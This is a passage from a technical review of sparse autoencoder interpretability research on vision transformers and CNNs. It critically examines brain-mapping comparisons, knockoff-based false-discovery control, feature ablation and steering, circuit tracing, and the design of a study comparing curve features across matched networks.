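Thasarathan and colleagues compared the joint dictionary with separate SAEs for each network. Counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match, they found counterparts for 38% of the features in the supervised ViT's own SAE, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. They conclude that joint training reveals concepts that separate training may miss. But two SAEs trained separately on the same network also differ in many features, so the missing matches may come from different random seeds. Comparing pairs of such SAEs at the same cutoff would show how much of the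 mismatch is due to joint training.

Features active only in DINOv2 included ones for converging perspective lines and tilted views. Some SigLIP features responded both to an object and to its written name, such as a star and the word "star". Both kinds of feature fit how the networks were trained, but without a CNN trained in the same way, we can't tell whether they also depend on the architecture. The researchers could add a CLIP ResNet by resizing the output of its last stage to match the other networks' token grids, as they did with DINOv2's.

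### Matching features to the brain

*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE features from both architectures with the same brain recordings. Its method, SAE-BrainMap, uses functional MRI data from eight people, each of whom was meant to see 10,000 photographs three times. The researchers trained an SAE on every layer of five ViTs and a CLIP ResNet-50. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, they correlated its responses to the photographs with every feature's activations on them, and kept the highest correlation in any layer.

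The table shows the average of these best matches over voxels and people. The last column gives the average for a linear formula that the researchers trained to predict each voxel from a layer's activations, without the SAE.

| Network | Best SAE feature | Trained linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.233 | 0.275 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.231 | 0.190 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | 0.225 | 0.223 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.216 | 0.264 |
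| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 0.207 | 0.259 |
| SAM ViT, trained to outline objects | 0.198 | 0.242 |

The two CLIP networks are the most useful pair to compare because they share a training objective but differ in architecture. Their best-match scores are almost identical, with the ViT ahead for seven of the eight people but never by more than 0.005. The gap between the CLIP ViT and the ImageNet ViT, which share a basic architecture, is about ten times the average gap between the two CLIP networks. This looks like evidence that training matters more than architecture for how well features match the brain.

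The near-tie may depend on the method, since the linear formulas put the ViT well ahead. But those results are puzzling too. Before the ReLU, which is where Mao and colleagues measured them, an SAE feature's activations are themselves a linear formula applied to the layer. A well-fitted formula should therefore do at least about as well as the best feature, and for the ResNet it does worse. The fit may have been poor, in which case neither column is a reliable comparison of the two networks. (The study's highlighted maximum of 0.76 is also hard to reconcile with its own results, in which no single network exceeds 0.644.)

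Picking the best match from so many features raises the score even when none of them is related to the voxel. Each ViT-B layer has an SAE with 16 × 768 = 12,288 features, so there are 147,456 candidates per voxel across twelve layers. The best of that many unrelated signals would typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with 100 photographs, and about 0.05 with 9,000. Random noise therefore can't explain this study's average of 0.23, though it could easily do so in a study with only 100 photographs.

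Mao and colleagues' scores don't show whether the SAE contributes anything, because they have no null comparison. Any direction in a trained network's activations may carry some information about whether a photograph shows people, food or a landscape, and many voxels respond to such differences. A suitable comparison would be the best match among an equal number of random directions in the same layer, or among SAE features from an untrained network. If random directions reached 0.20, the SAE features would contribute little. Each network should also have the same number of candidates, because the dictionaries grow with layer width.

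The two CLIP networks could also have different features despite their similar averages. For one voxel, the ViT's best feature might respond to faces and the ResNet's to skin tones, yet both could score equally. Mao and colleagues could check this by correlating the two features on new photographs.

In the last layer of the CLIP ViT, the features that best matched brain regions known to prefer faces, bodies, scenes, words and food responded to those same things. In *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), however, the DINOv3 SAE features that best predicted activity in a face region responded to both faces and text. The SAE also predicted brain responses less accurately than the study's own method, which builds features from visual prototypes.

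### Controlling false discoveries

When researchers test thousands of features, some will appear related to a label or a voxel by accident. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but no connection with the label beyond what the original features already contain. The method fits one classifier to the features and their knockoffs together, and calculates for each feature

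$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight for the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight for the knockoff. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive values are accidental. The method selects features with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

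$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le-\tau\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge\tau\}}\le q$$

With $q$ = 0.1, on average no more than 10% of the selected features should be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using labels for positive and negative movie reviews. The method selected 129 of the 512 most active SAE features, so at most 11 features can have had an equally large negative value, since (1 + 11)/129 is just under 0.1.

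Enkhbayar overstates the result by describing the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations. A feature for the names of actors could be genuine and have nothing to do with whether a review is positive. The method can also reject a useful feature if another one carries the same information. The guarantee also depends on knockoffs that imitate the features accurately. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which describes SAE features poorly because they are never negative and usually zero.

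*Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) had already used knockoffs to select concepts for explaining image classifiers. Some concepts were learned without labels by a variational autoencoder, and others were trained on labeled concepts. In tests with synthetic data, knockoffs kept the share of false discoveries below the 10% target, while selecting concepts with an ordinary sparsity penalty usually didn't. Neither this study nor Enkhbayar's tested knockoffs on SAE features from a vision model, because the concepts here didn't come from SAEs and Enkhbayar's features came from a different kind of model.

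SAE-BrainMap would be a natural place to try this method, with a voxel's response in place of the review label. But Enkhbayar's version needs fewer features than examples, and a ViT-B with an SAE on every layer has 147,456 features for about 9,000 photographs. Researchers would first have to choose a smaller set of features, using photographs they then leave out of the test.

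## What happens when features are removed or changed

A feature can reappear in every SAE trained on a network and still have no effect on the network's output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from neuroscience that explains why. A unit's receptive field is what it responds to, and its projective field is what its activity changes later in the network. Top-activating images give evidence only about the receptive field.

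The simplest case is a feature in the last layer, where the activations go directly into a linear classifier. A feature $j$ with activation $z_j$ and direction $d_j$ adds $z_j\,(d_j\cdot w_c)$ to the score for category $c$, where $w_c$ is the classifier's weight vector for that category. Fel and colleagues used the average of this quantity to rank DINOv2's features by importance. Suppose a whisker feature has an activation of 4, and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the weights for both "tabby" and "tiger cat". It adds 2 points to both scores, so it can't affect which of the two is higher. If the dot product is 0 for every category, the feature has no effect on the answer, even if it responds reliably to whiskers.

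### Ablation and steering

In earlier layers, attention and nonlinear functions come between the feature and the answer, so researchers have to change the feature and run the rest of the network:

$$x' = x - z_j d_j \quad\text{(ablation)}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha\, d_j \quad\text{(steering)}$$

Ablation removes a feature's contribution, and steering adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of its direction. If ablation eliminates a behavior, the feature was necessary for it on the inputs tested. If steering produces the behavior, the feature was sufficient in that context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that another feature might compensate on different inputs.

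Both tests can mislead. When several features carry the same information, removing one may change nothing because the others remain. In a preliminary check on language models, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that removing a single feature rarely changed a behavior known to be linked to it. A large effect can also mislead, because any sufficiently large change to the activations will damage the network. A good control therefore removes other features that are active about as often and as strongly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine selected features from a language model cut its accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine matched features left it at 93.6% on average.

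The SAE is another source of error. If researchers replace the original activations with an edited reconstruction, the network also loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. They can avoid this loss by changing only the feature's contribution, as in the formulas above, or account for it by comparing the result with that of an unedited reconstruction.

### Where a feature is active and what activates it

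Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. This is safe in an early CNN layer. A unit in the first stage of ResNet-50 has a receptive field at most 35 pixels across, so nothing outside that square can have caused its activation. In a ViT, attention spans the whole image from the first layer, so a feature's activation at one patch can be caused by content anywhere in the image.

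The guarantee weakens in a CNN's late layers, because their receptive fields cover the whole photograph. Sharma measured this for eight SAE features in the last stage of the ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft. Blurring only the patch where a feature was most active lowered its activation there by 0.31 on average, while blurring the 3 × 3 block of patches around that point lowered it by 1.58, about five times as much. Most of what activated these features was therefore next to the active patch, not inside it. The cause was still mostly nearby, which isn't guaranteed in a ViT.

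In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) looked for what causes SAE features to activate in a CLIP ViT-L/14. They trained an SAE on each layer. Starting from the token where a feature was most active, they used AttnLRP to trace the activation back to the image. AttnLRP divides the activation among the inputs of each layer in turn until every image patch has a score. The patches with high scores are the feature's effective receptive field on that image.

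One feature, labeled "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. The scores pointed instead to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature was active only when the pills appeared with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the active patch might have called it a floor feature. Another feature seemed to respond to open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description.

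To estimate how common this is, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer and counted those whose most active patches didn't match the high-scoring ones. They found few before layer 9, all active only on the CLS token, which has no location in the image. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22.

A count of 14 out of 100 features is compatible with a true share of roughly 8% to 22%. The sample may also be unrepresentative. Han and colleagues used Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that the first features must reconstruct the activations without the later ones. The first features tend to be broader, and broad features may be more likely to depend on distant context. A random sample and a second rater would give a more reliable figure.

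In the main check, an insertion test, Han and colleagues started with a blank image, added patches from the original in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. It returned faster when they ranked patches by AttnLRP attribution score than by the feature's own activation. AttnLRP also did better than three other attribution methods, including plain gradients. For features that were active on the patches that caused them to activate, the improvement over activation ranking was modest, as one would expect.

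The insertion test matters because it changes the input by adding patches, whereas attribution scores are only estimates. However, a mostly blank image is unlike anything in CLIP's training, so a feature may respond to it unusually. The study also doesn't compare ViTs with CNNs. The "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2, which disappeared when Fel and colleagues masked the animal, show that the problem isn't limited to CLIP.

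### Edits to birds and beaches

To test what features do, Stevens and colleagues suppressed them in the SAEs they had trained on layer 11 of CLIP and DINOv2. For CLIP, they trained a linear classifier to recognize 200 bird species from the CLS token, and it reached 79.9% accuracy. For DINOv2, they trained a linear classifier to label each patch of a scene, and suppressed the feature being tested in every patch of the image, not just the relevant ones.

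| Task | Feature suppressed | Effect on the target | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CLIP) | Blue feathers | Blue jay becomes Clark's nutcracker | One answer per image |
| Bird species (CLIP) | Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird becomes gray kingbird | One answer per image |
| Bird species (CLIP) | Black necklace | Canada warbler becomes Wilson's warbler | One answer per image |
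| Bird species (CLIP) | Red feathers | Purple finch becomes field sparrow | One answer per image |
| Scene labels (DINOv2) | Sand | Sand becomes "earth, ground" and "water" | Little change |
| Scene labels (DINOv2) | Toilet | Toilet disappears | Little change |
| Scene labels (DINOv2) | Car | Cars disappear | A van disappears too |

The new answers make sense, since a gray kingbird looks much like a tropical kingbird without the yellow chest. The sand edit is a more convincing test because the rest of the image serves as a control. Changing every patch could have altered labels throughout the image, but the visible changes were mostly confined to the sand.

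The bird edits are limited evidence that the blue-feather feature has a specific effect. Similar species are probably the classifier's second choice already, so any damage to the activations might change its prediction from blue jay to one of them. Removing other features that are equally active on the same bird would show whether the blue-feather feature is different. Stevens and colleagues present the edits as qualitative demonstrations, without success rates or random-feature controls. For the scene edits, counting how many patches outside the target change label across the whole test set would measure some side effects, but it would miss those that change the scores without changing which label is highest.

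### Turning an edited feature back into an image

A changed answer doesn't show exactly which visual property a feature represents. Two features can be active on the same feathers, one for the presence of a pattern and the other for its density. To tell such features apart, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (*From Activation to Intervention*, 2026) edited the patch tokens of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 and used a decoder to turn the tokens back into an image. The images that most strongly activated one feature suggested that it could represent pale tail feathers, the position of the tail or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which supported the interpretation that it represents color.

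They then tested whether these edited images help predict a feature's activation. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, was given evidence about a feature and had to choose which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would give 50%. For DINOv3 on a set of North American birds, accuracy was 66.3% with the top-activating images alone, 73.0% with low-activation images added, and 74.8% with the edited images added as well. Adding edited images to the other two kinds improved accuracy in seven of eight settings, but low-activation images, which require no edits, helped considerably more.

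The edits also didn't always work. In the tests of agreement, individual patch features moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. For CLS features, the researchers instead combined the patch features that most influenced the target, and the figure rose to 87.0%. Either the SAE or the image decoder could have caused the failures. In one example, the most influential patch feature was an "Elsewhere" feature, so the evidence for a property of the whole image came partly from patches that don't show the object.

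### Circuits in the residual stream

Editing a single feature shows what it does, but not how it works with features in other layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which surveyed 6,600 features by hand, also traced these connections. It treats a ViT as a graph. Each node is either an SAE feature in the residual stream or the part of a layer that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and each edge links nodes in neighboring layers. A circuit is a small part of this graph that accounts for one answer, and the researchers find it in four steps.

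1. They choose a quantity $m$ to explain, usually the score of the target category minus the average score of all categories.
2. In the last layer, they select the $k$ nodes with the most influence on $m$.
3. In the layer before, they estimate how much each node $u$ affects $m$ through each selected node $d$:

$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u-u')$$

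4. They keep the $k$ nodes with the largest total influence on the selected nodes, then repeat the process until they reach the first layer.

Here $u'$ is the node's median activation over the dataset. Suppose a "green" feature has an activation of 3 and a median of 0. If raising it by 1 raises a "Granny Smith" feature by 0.5, and raising that feature by 1 raises $m$ by 0.2, the edge from "green" to "Granny Smith" has an importance of 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.3. Gradients in ViTs are noisy, so the researchers also correct them by blocking some of the paths they take backward through the model.

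For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contained green features in the early layers, round shapes from layer 6, round fruit in layer 8 and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. The researchers also explained the activation of a curve feature. Color-contrast features led to a line feature, and line features led to curve features, the same order as in InceptionV1. This suggests that the two networks build curves in a similar way, but the evidence is only a few examples, and any network would be expected to build curves from lines.

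The study evaluates circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs with three measures. If $G$ is the full graph, $C$ the circuit and $\emptyset$ an empty circuit, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(G)-m(\emptyset)}$$

Faithfulness is the share of the target score that the circuit produces by itself. Completeness applies the same formula to the rest of the network, so lower is better, and the study reports 1 minus completeness. Suppose the full network scores 10, the empty circuit 2, the circuit alone 9.2 and the network without the circuit 2.4. Faithfulness is (9.2 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 90%, completeness is (2.4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 5%, and the reported value is 95%.

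Causality measures whether the circuit's connections are real. It is the average relative drop in activation among the circuit's nodes in later layers when its nodes in one layer are ablated. If ablation lowers two later features from 4 to 2 and from 5 to 4, causality is (50% + 20%)/2 = 35%.

| Circuit | Faithfulness, supervised ViT | Faithfulness, DINOv2 | Faithfulness, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
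| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected features, uncorrected gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The feature circuits are far more faithful than random circuits or the neuron circuits, so the selected features contribute to the answer. The gradient correction also has a large effect, accounting for 30 of the 55 points between random and selected features in CLIP.

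Each score combines results for circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them. Random circuits score as high as 30% because the large ones contain most of the network. For the same reason, the 94.1% score isn't the faithfulness of the circuits the study illustrates, which have only three features per layer. A circuit can also be faithful without being fully interpretable, because its nodes can include SAE errors, as they do in one of the position circuits.

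The other two measures separate selected features from random ones less well. On 1 minus completeness, selected features score above 99% in all three networks, but random features score 78% to 90%, evidently because removing many random features is enough to ruin the answer. On causality, selected features score about 54% and random ones 31% to 36%. A method originally designed for CNNs does as well or slightly better on causality, but its faithfulness is only 37% to 56%.

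### What averaging over tokens discards

The method keeps the circuits small by averaging each feature over all tokens. A ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, so a connection between two features could involve 197 × 197 pairs of tokens. The method reduces these to a single number. Estimating the connections this way is about 200 times faster.

The average doesn't show where a feature is active. Across 197 tokens, a feature with an activation of 197 on one token and 0 on the rest has the same average as one with an activation of 1 everywhere. Effects can also cancel. If a feature raises the target score from one patch and lowers it by the same amount from another, its total importance is zero, and the circuit may omit it. Gu and colleagues avoid this cancellation by summing absolute values when they select patch features.

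As a result, the circuits can't show how a ViT uses the arrangement of parts. Early features that describe only the contents of a piece would have about the same averages in both images of a visual anagram, even though the images show different animals. The circuits also don't show which attention heads or MLPs carry the information, or whether it reached the CLS token directly or through other patches. The blocked-attention experiments on DINOv2 suggest this exchange between patches is important.

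### Removing graffiti from freight cars

The researchers also used their circuits to correct a known fault. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and a network can learn to treat graffiti as evidence for a freight car. The researchers tested this category and six others with similar known faults, including bird feeders for hummingbirds, eucalyptus for koalas and tennis courts for rackets. For each category, they traced a circuit for a single image, with three features per layer, then picked out the misleading feature by hand and ablated it.

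The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a photograph of the real object scores higher than one showing only the misleading feature. Ablating one feature per category raised the average AUC from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, which analyzes all of a category's training images, reached 0.917, so the ablation achieved about four fifths of that improvement. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

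This is some of the best evidence that SAE features in a ViT affect its answers, because the researchers predicted a specific change and measured it on many images. But the overall accuracy could hide damage to the seven categories. They make up 0.7% of ImageNet, so a drop of 0.1 points overall could mean a drop of about 14 points in those categories. Reporting their accuracy separately would show whether this happened. The study also didn't ablate other features from the same layer as a control, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depends on choosing the right one.

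### Few comparable experiments in CNNs

Researchers removed parts of convolutional networks long before they used SAEs. *GAN Dissection* (2018) switched off groups of units in an image generator, and the more tree-linked units it switched off, the more trees disappeared from the images. Experiments that remove SAE features from a CNN are much rarer. Bozoukov's tracing experiment in InceptionV1 removed the activation most closely related to a feature, not the feature itself.

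Sharma's study of the ConvNeXt is the closest counterpart to the ViT edits. Sharma chose eight interpretable features, such as ones for landing gear and fuselage windows, and set each to zero on the 50 test patches that activated it most.

| Change | Drop in the correct category's score | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removed at one position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature removed at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
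| Active patch blurred | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| 3 × 3 region around it blurred | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Random 3 × 3 region blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |

The features were active in parts of the image that mattered to the classifier, but removing them had little effect on its output. A landing-gear feature can be a good guide to where the evidence is even if it contributes little of that evidence. Removing a feature at one position has a very small effect partly because average pooling divides any change there by 49.

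Removing a feature at all positions also had little effect, possibly because the SAE, which explained 99.8% of the variance, divided the evidence among many features. Blurring a region removes everything in it, while ablating one feature leaves any others that respond to the same landing gear. Removing a group of related features would test this explanation. Sharma compared each feature with a randomly chosen one, whose removal had almost no effect, but most of the 8,192 features are probably inactive on a given image. Features that were about equally active would have been a stricter control.

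Melander and colleagues applied the same SAE-based method to a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B. They trained their SAEs on each channel's estimated contribution to the network's top answer instead of on the channel's activations. Each SAE feature was a group of channels that act together, and they removed the channels with the highest weights in the group. In the ResNet, removing 2% of the channels in one layer greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders but left other categories largely unaffected. Removing channels was less effective in the ViT.

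Melander and colleagues also selected channels using SAEs trained on ordinary activations. In the deeper half of the ViT, the SAE features correlated with the target category, but removing the selected channels hurt other categories more than the target. A feature's correlation with a category was therefore a poor guide to its effect. The researchers suggest that the channels may suppress the category they represent.

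The weaker results in the ViT aren't good evidence of a difference between the architectures. The researchers used nearly the same SAE settings as for the ResNet, and they summed contributions over all tokens, which they say may not suit a ViT. They also removed whole channels, each of which can carry parts of many features.

We therefore don't know whether individual SAE features influence a ViT's answers more than a CNN's. Stevens and colleagues changed the predicted species of a bird by suppressing one feature, while Sharma's interventions changed no answers, but the two studies used different networks, layers, SAEs and tasks, and Stevens and colleagues showed selected examples. The same uncertainty applies to the curve features found in both families. The SAE studies of InceptionV1 didn't remove these features, so we know only that they resemble the ViT's curve features in what activates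 them. Their effects on later layers may differ.

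## How to validate a sparse autoencoder method on Vision Transformer features

Saying that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) result carries over to ViTs can mean three things. The first is that the method works on ViTs, meaning that the SAE keeps the information the ViT uses and its features are easier to interpret than the network's own neurons. The second is that a particular CNN feature also exists in a ViT. The third is that this feature has the same function in both networks, so removing it has similar effects.

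Researchers need only a ViT and good baselines to show that an SAE method works. To show that a feature exists in both a CNN and a ViT, they need networks with matched training and the same test images for each. To show that the feature has the same function in both, they also have to remove it from each network and compare the effects. Each claim needs its own test because a ViT could have curve features that its later layers don't use, or an SAE could work well on a ViT that has no curve features.

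One study of curve features could test all three claims. If the InceptionV1 findings carry over, SAE features will respond to every orientation from 0° to 360°, including some at which no single neuron's response peaks. Researchers can draw the curves themselves, so they don't have to guess a feature's meaning from the photographs that activate it most.

### Choosing the two networks

Three ready-made pairs come close to matching.

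| CNN and ViT | Shared training | Parameters (millions) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 | Same captioned images, same objective | 38 and 86 | The ViT is larger and more accurate |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 | Same captioned images, same objective | 89 and 87 | ConvNeXt also cuts the image into patches |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 | Same teacher network | 89 and 86 | The CNN learned by imitating a ViT |

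The DINOv3 pair is nearly equal in size and ImageNet accuracy, but the CNN was trained to imitate a ViT, so it might have the same features as its ViT counterpart only because of that training. The pair is therefore better for showing differences than similarities. If the CNN still lacks a feature that the ViT has, that feature probably depends on architecture.

OpenAI's CLIP pair is the best place to start because its ResNet has no patch grid, which matters for the tests with small shifts. The ResNet's final pooling step uses attention, but that comes after the layers of interest. The study should then repeat the main tests on the CLIP ConvNeXt and ViT that Vishniakov and colleagues compared, which are nearly equal in size and accuracy. If both pairs give the same result, the larger size of OpenAI's ViT is unlikely to explain it.

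Comparisons of curve features especially need models trained with the same objective. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, showed striped patterns at 36 orientations to ViTs trained in five different ways, and measured whether patterns with similar orientations had similar activations. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, this relationship lasted until about 60% of the way through the network. In AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next part of a sequence, it disappeared after about 10%, and in a masked autoencoder it was still getting stronger in the last layer. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the type of training matters more than data or architecture. They tested only ViTs, so their conclusion about architecture doesn't extend to CNNs, but the differences are large enough to spoil a comparison between, for example, a supervised CNN and a DINOv2 ViT.

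### Matching layers and counting vectors

ResNet-50's third stage and every layer of ViT-B/16 have a 14 × 14 grid, so each photograph gives 196 vectors in both networks.

Matching depth is harder. Raghu and colleagues found that roughly the lower half of a ResNet corresponds to the lowest quarter of a ViT, which would pair the first block of the ResNet's third stage with the ViT's third layer. But their networks were trained on labels, and InceptionV1's curve detectors are on a finer 28 × 28 grid. The study should therefore cover the end of the ResNet's second stage, all six blocks of its third stage and the first six layers of the ViT. To avoid favoring the network with more layers to choose from, researchers could use half of the test curves to choose the best layer in each network and report results only for the other half.

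At 196 patches per photograph, ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs give about 251 million vectors per pass. Four passes would provide the billion training examples that Bozoukov used, and twenty would provide Gorton's 5 billion. Gorton sampled only ten positions from each photograph, so those 5 billion examples were about 12.8 million different vectors, each repeated hundreds of times. Using all positions gives almost twenty times as many different vectors, although neighboring patches are often similar. It also includes the weak activations that Gorton's sampling mostly left out. An SAE for the CLS token would get only 1.28 million vectors per pass, one from each photograph.

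The dictionaries for both networks should be the same size, for example 12,288 entries. The usual practice of multiplying the layer's width by 16 would give the ResNet 16,384 entries, a third more, and so more chances to have a feature for any given curve. Researchers also need to vary the number of active features, say from 16 to 128, so that they can compare the networks at the same sparsity and at the same reconstruction error. One random seed is enough for choosing layers, but the main results need at least five.

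### Choosing the dictionary

Whether an SAE finds a feature can depend on the type of SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

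When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, with some features much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three only 7% to 9%, mostly those that appeared most often. Explained variance was about 71% for all four, so it could not be used to detect that TopK had recovered several times as many true features as the others.

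This is a good reason to use TopK, but it may not do best on a vision network. The artificial directions were random, whereas those for neighboring curve orientations are probably similar.

Similar directions are a problem for an ordinary SAE because it scores all the entries in one step. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, propose an alternative based on matching pursuit, which chooses one entry at a time:

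$$j_t = \arg\max_j\, d_j\cdot r_{t-1}, \qquad z_t = d_{j_t}\cdot r_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = r_{t-1} - z_t\, d_{j_t}$$

Here $r_0$ is the activation vector after subtracting a learned offset, and $d_j$ is the direction of entry $j$. Each step finds the direction that best matches what remains of the vector, then subtracts that direction's contribution.

For a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the vector (2, 1) has scores of 2.0, 2.2 and 1.0. With $k$ = 2 and an encoder that uses the same directions, a TopK SAE keeps the two highest scores and produces (3.76, 1.32), a squared error of 3.2. It overshoots because the two entries account for much of the same content. Matching pursuit picks the second entry, which leaves (0.24, −0.32), and then adds only 0.24 of the first, which reduces the squared error to 0.10. A trained TopK encoder could learn to avoid some of this overshoot,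 but it would still have to choose all its entries at once.

The example also shows that matching pursuit can reconstruct a vector well from the wrong entries. This would have happened if the network had built the vector from two parts of (1, 0) and one part of (0, 1).

Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each SAE had 1,000 dictionary entries, of which 10 could be active for a given image. In the SAE that used matching pursuit, the entries chosen first looked like whole digits, and later ones added individual pen strokes. The other SAEs showed little sign of this order. The researchers take this as a hint that matching pursuit can find hierarchical features, where a general feature and its more specific details have similar directions.

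The digit experiment only hints at a coarse-to-fine order, because matching pursuit always removes the largest available component first, which builds in some of that progression. The digits are also raw images, so the experiment can't show that a trained network represents objects in this order. A matching-pursuit SAE is still a useful second check for curves. It might describe a 60° curve with one dictionary entry where TopK uses two neighboring ones. If both dictionaries cover all orientations, the result is less likely to depend on how the SAE selects its features.

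### What the SAE has to beat

An SAE can score well on the usual tests without having learned much. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. They froze the decoder's directions in one version and the encoder in another. In the third, they let the decoder's directions move only as long as each one's cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or higher.

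| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, rated automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds, because a minimum cosine of 0.8 with its starting point lets a direction turn by up to 37°. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to the starting point. The versions with a fully frozen encoder or decoder are therefore cleaner tests. All three take little extra work because researchers can train them with the same code.

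An SAE can also be compared with one trained on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for language models of several sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In the larger models, automatic interpretability scores were often similar for trained and random networks. Scores were much lower when the researchers replaced the inputs with noise, so the features seem to reflect structure in the text, which even a random network passes on. But the trained models' features became more abstract in later layers, where they responded to a wider range of words, while the random models' features stayed tied to one or a few.

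Both studies used language models, so it isn't known how large these effects are in vision. Random networks could be an even stronger baseline for curves. An untrained filter responds more strongly to some orientations than to others, simply because its weights aren't symmetrical. Mohan and colleagues also found many orientation-selective units early in a ViT's training. The study therefore needs SAEs trained on randomly initialized copies of both networks. (The random ResNet's normalization statistics would have to be recalculated, or its activations could grow or shrink from layer to layer.)

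Principal component analysis (PCA) is another baseline that takes little compute. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. So an SAE that beats a CNN's neurons may still be no better than PCA.

Among the earlier studies, only Olson and colleagues compared a ViT's SAE features with random directions, counting how many of each matched groups of ImageNet categories. The SAE clearly outperformed the random directions. None of DINOv2's original dimensions matched a group, but this is weaker evidence because there were only an eighth as many of them. At the random directions' match rate, one would expect only 0.75 matches.

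### Are neurons a stronger baseline than researchers assumed?

In October and November 2026, several groups argued that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had believed. Most of their evidence comes from language models.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on how broadly one defines a job.

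Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons by removing activations from another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of the neurons, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage or in random text. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), extended the removal test to 23 models. For the same increase in loss, the Gemma 3 models needed 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons, compared with 7.8% in Qwen. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more in total, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

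Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, found that a language model's neurons rarely mix unrelated concepts and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

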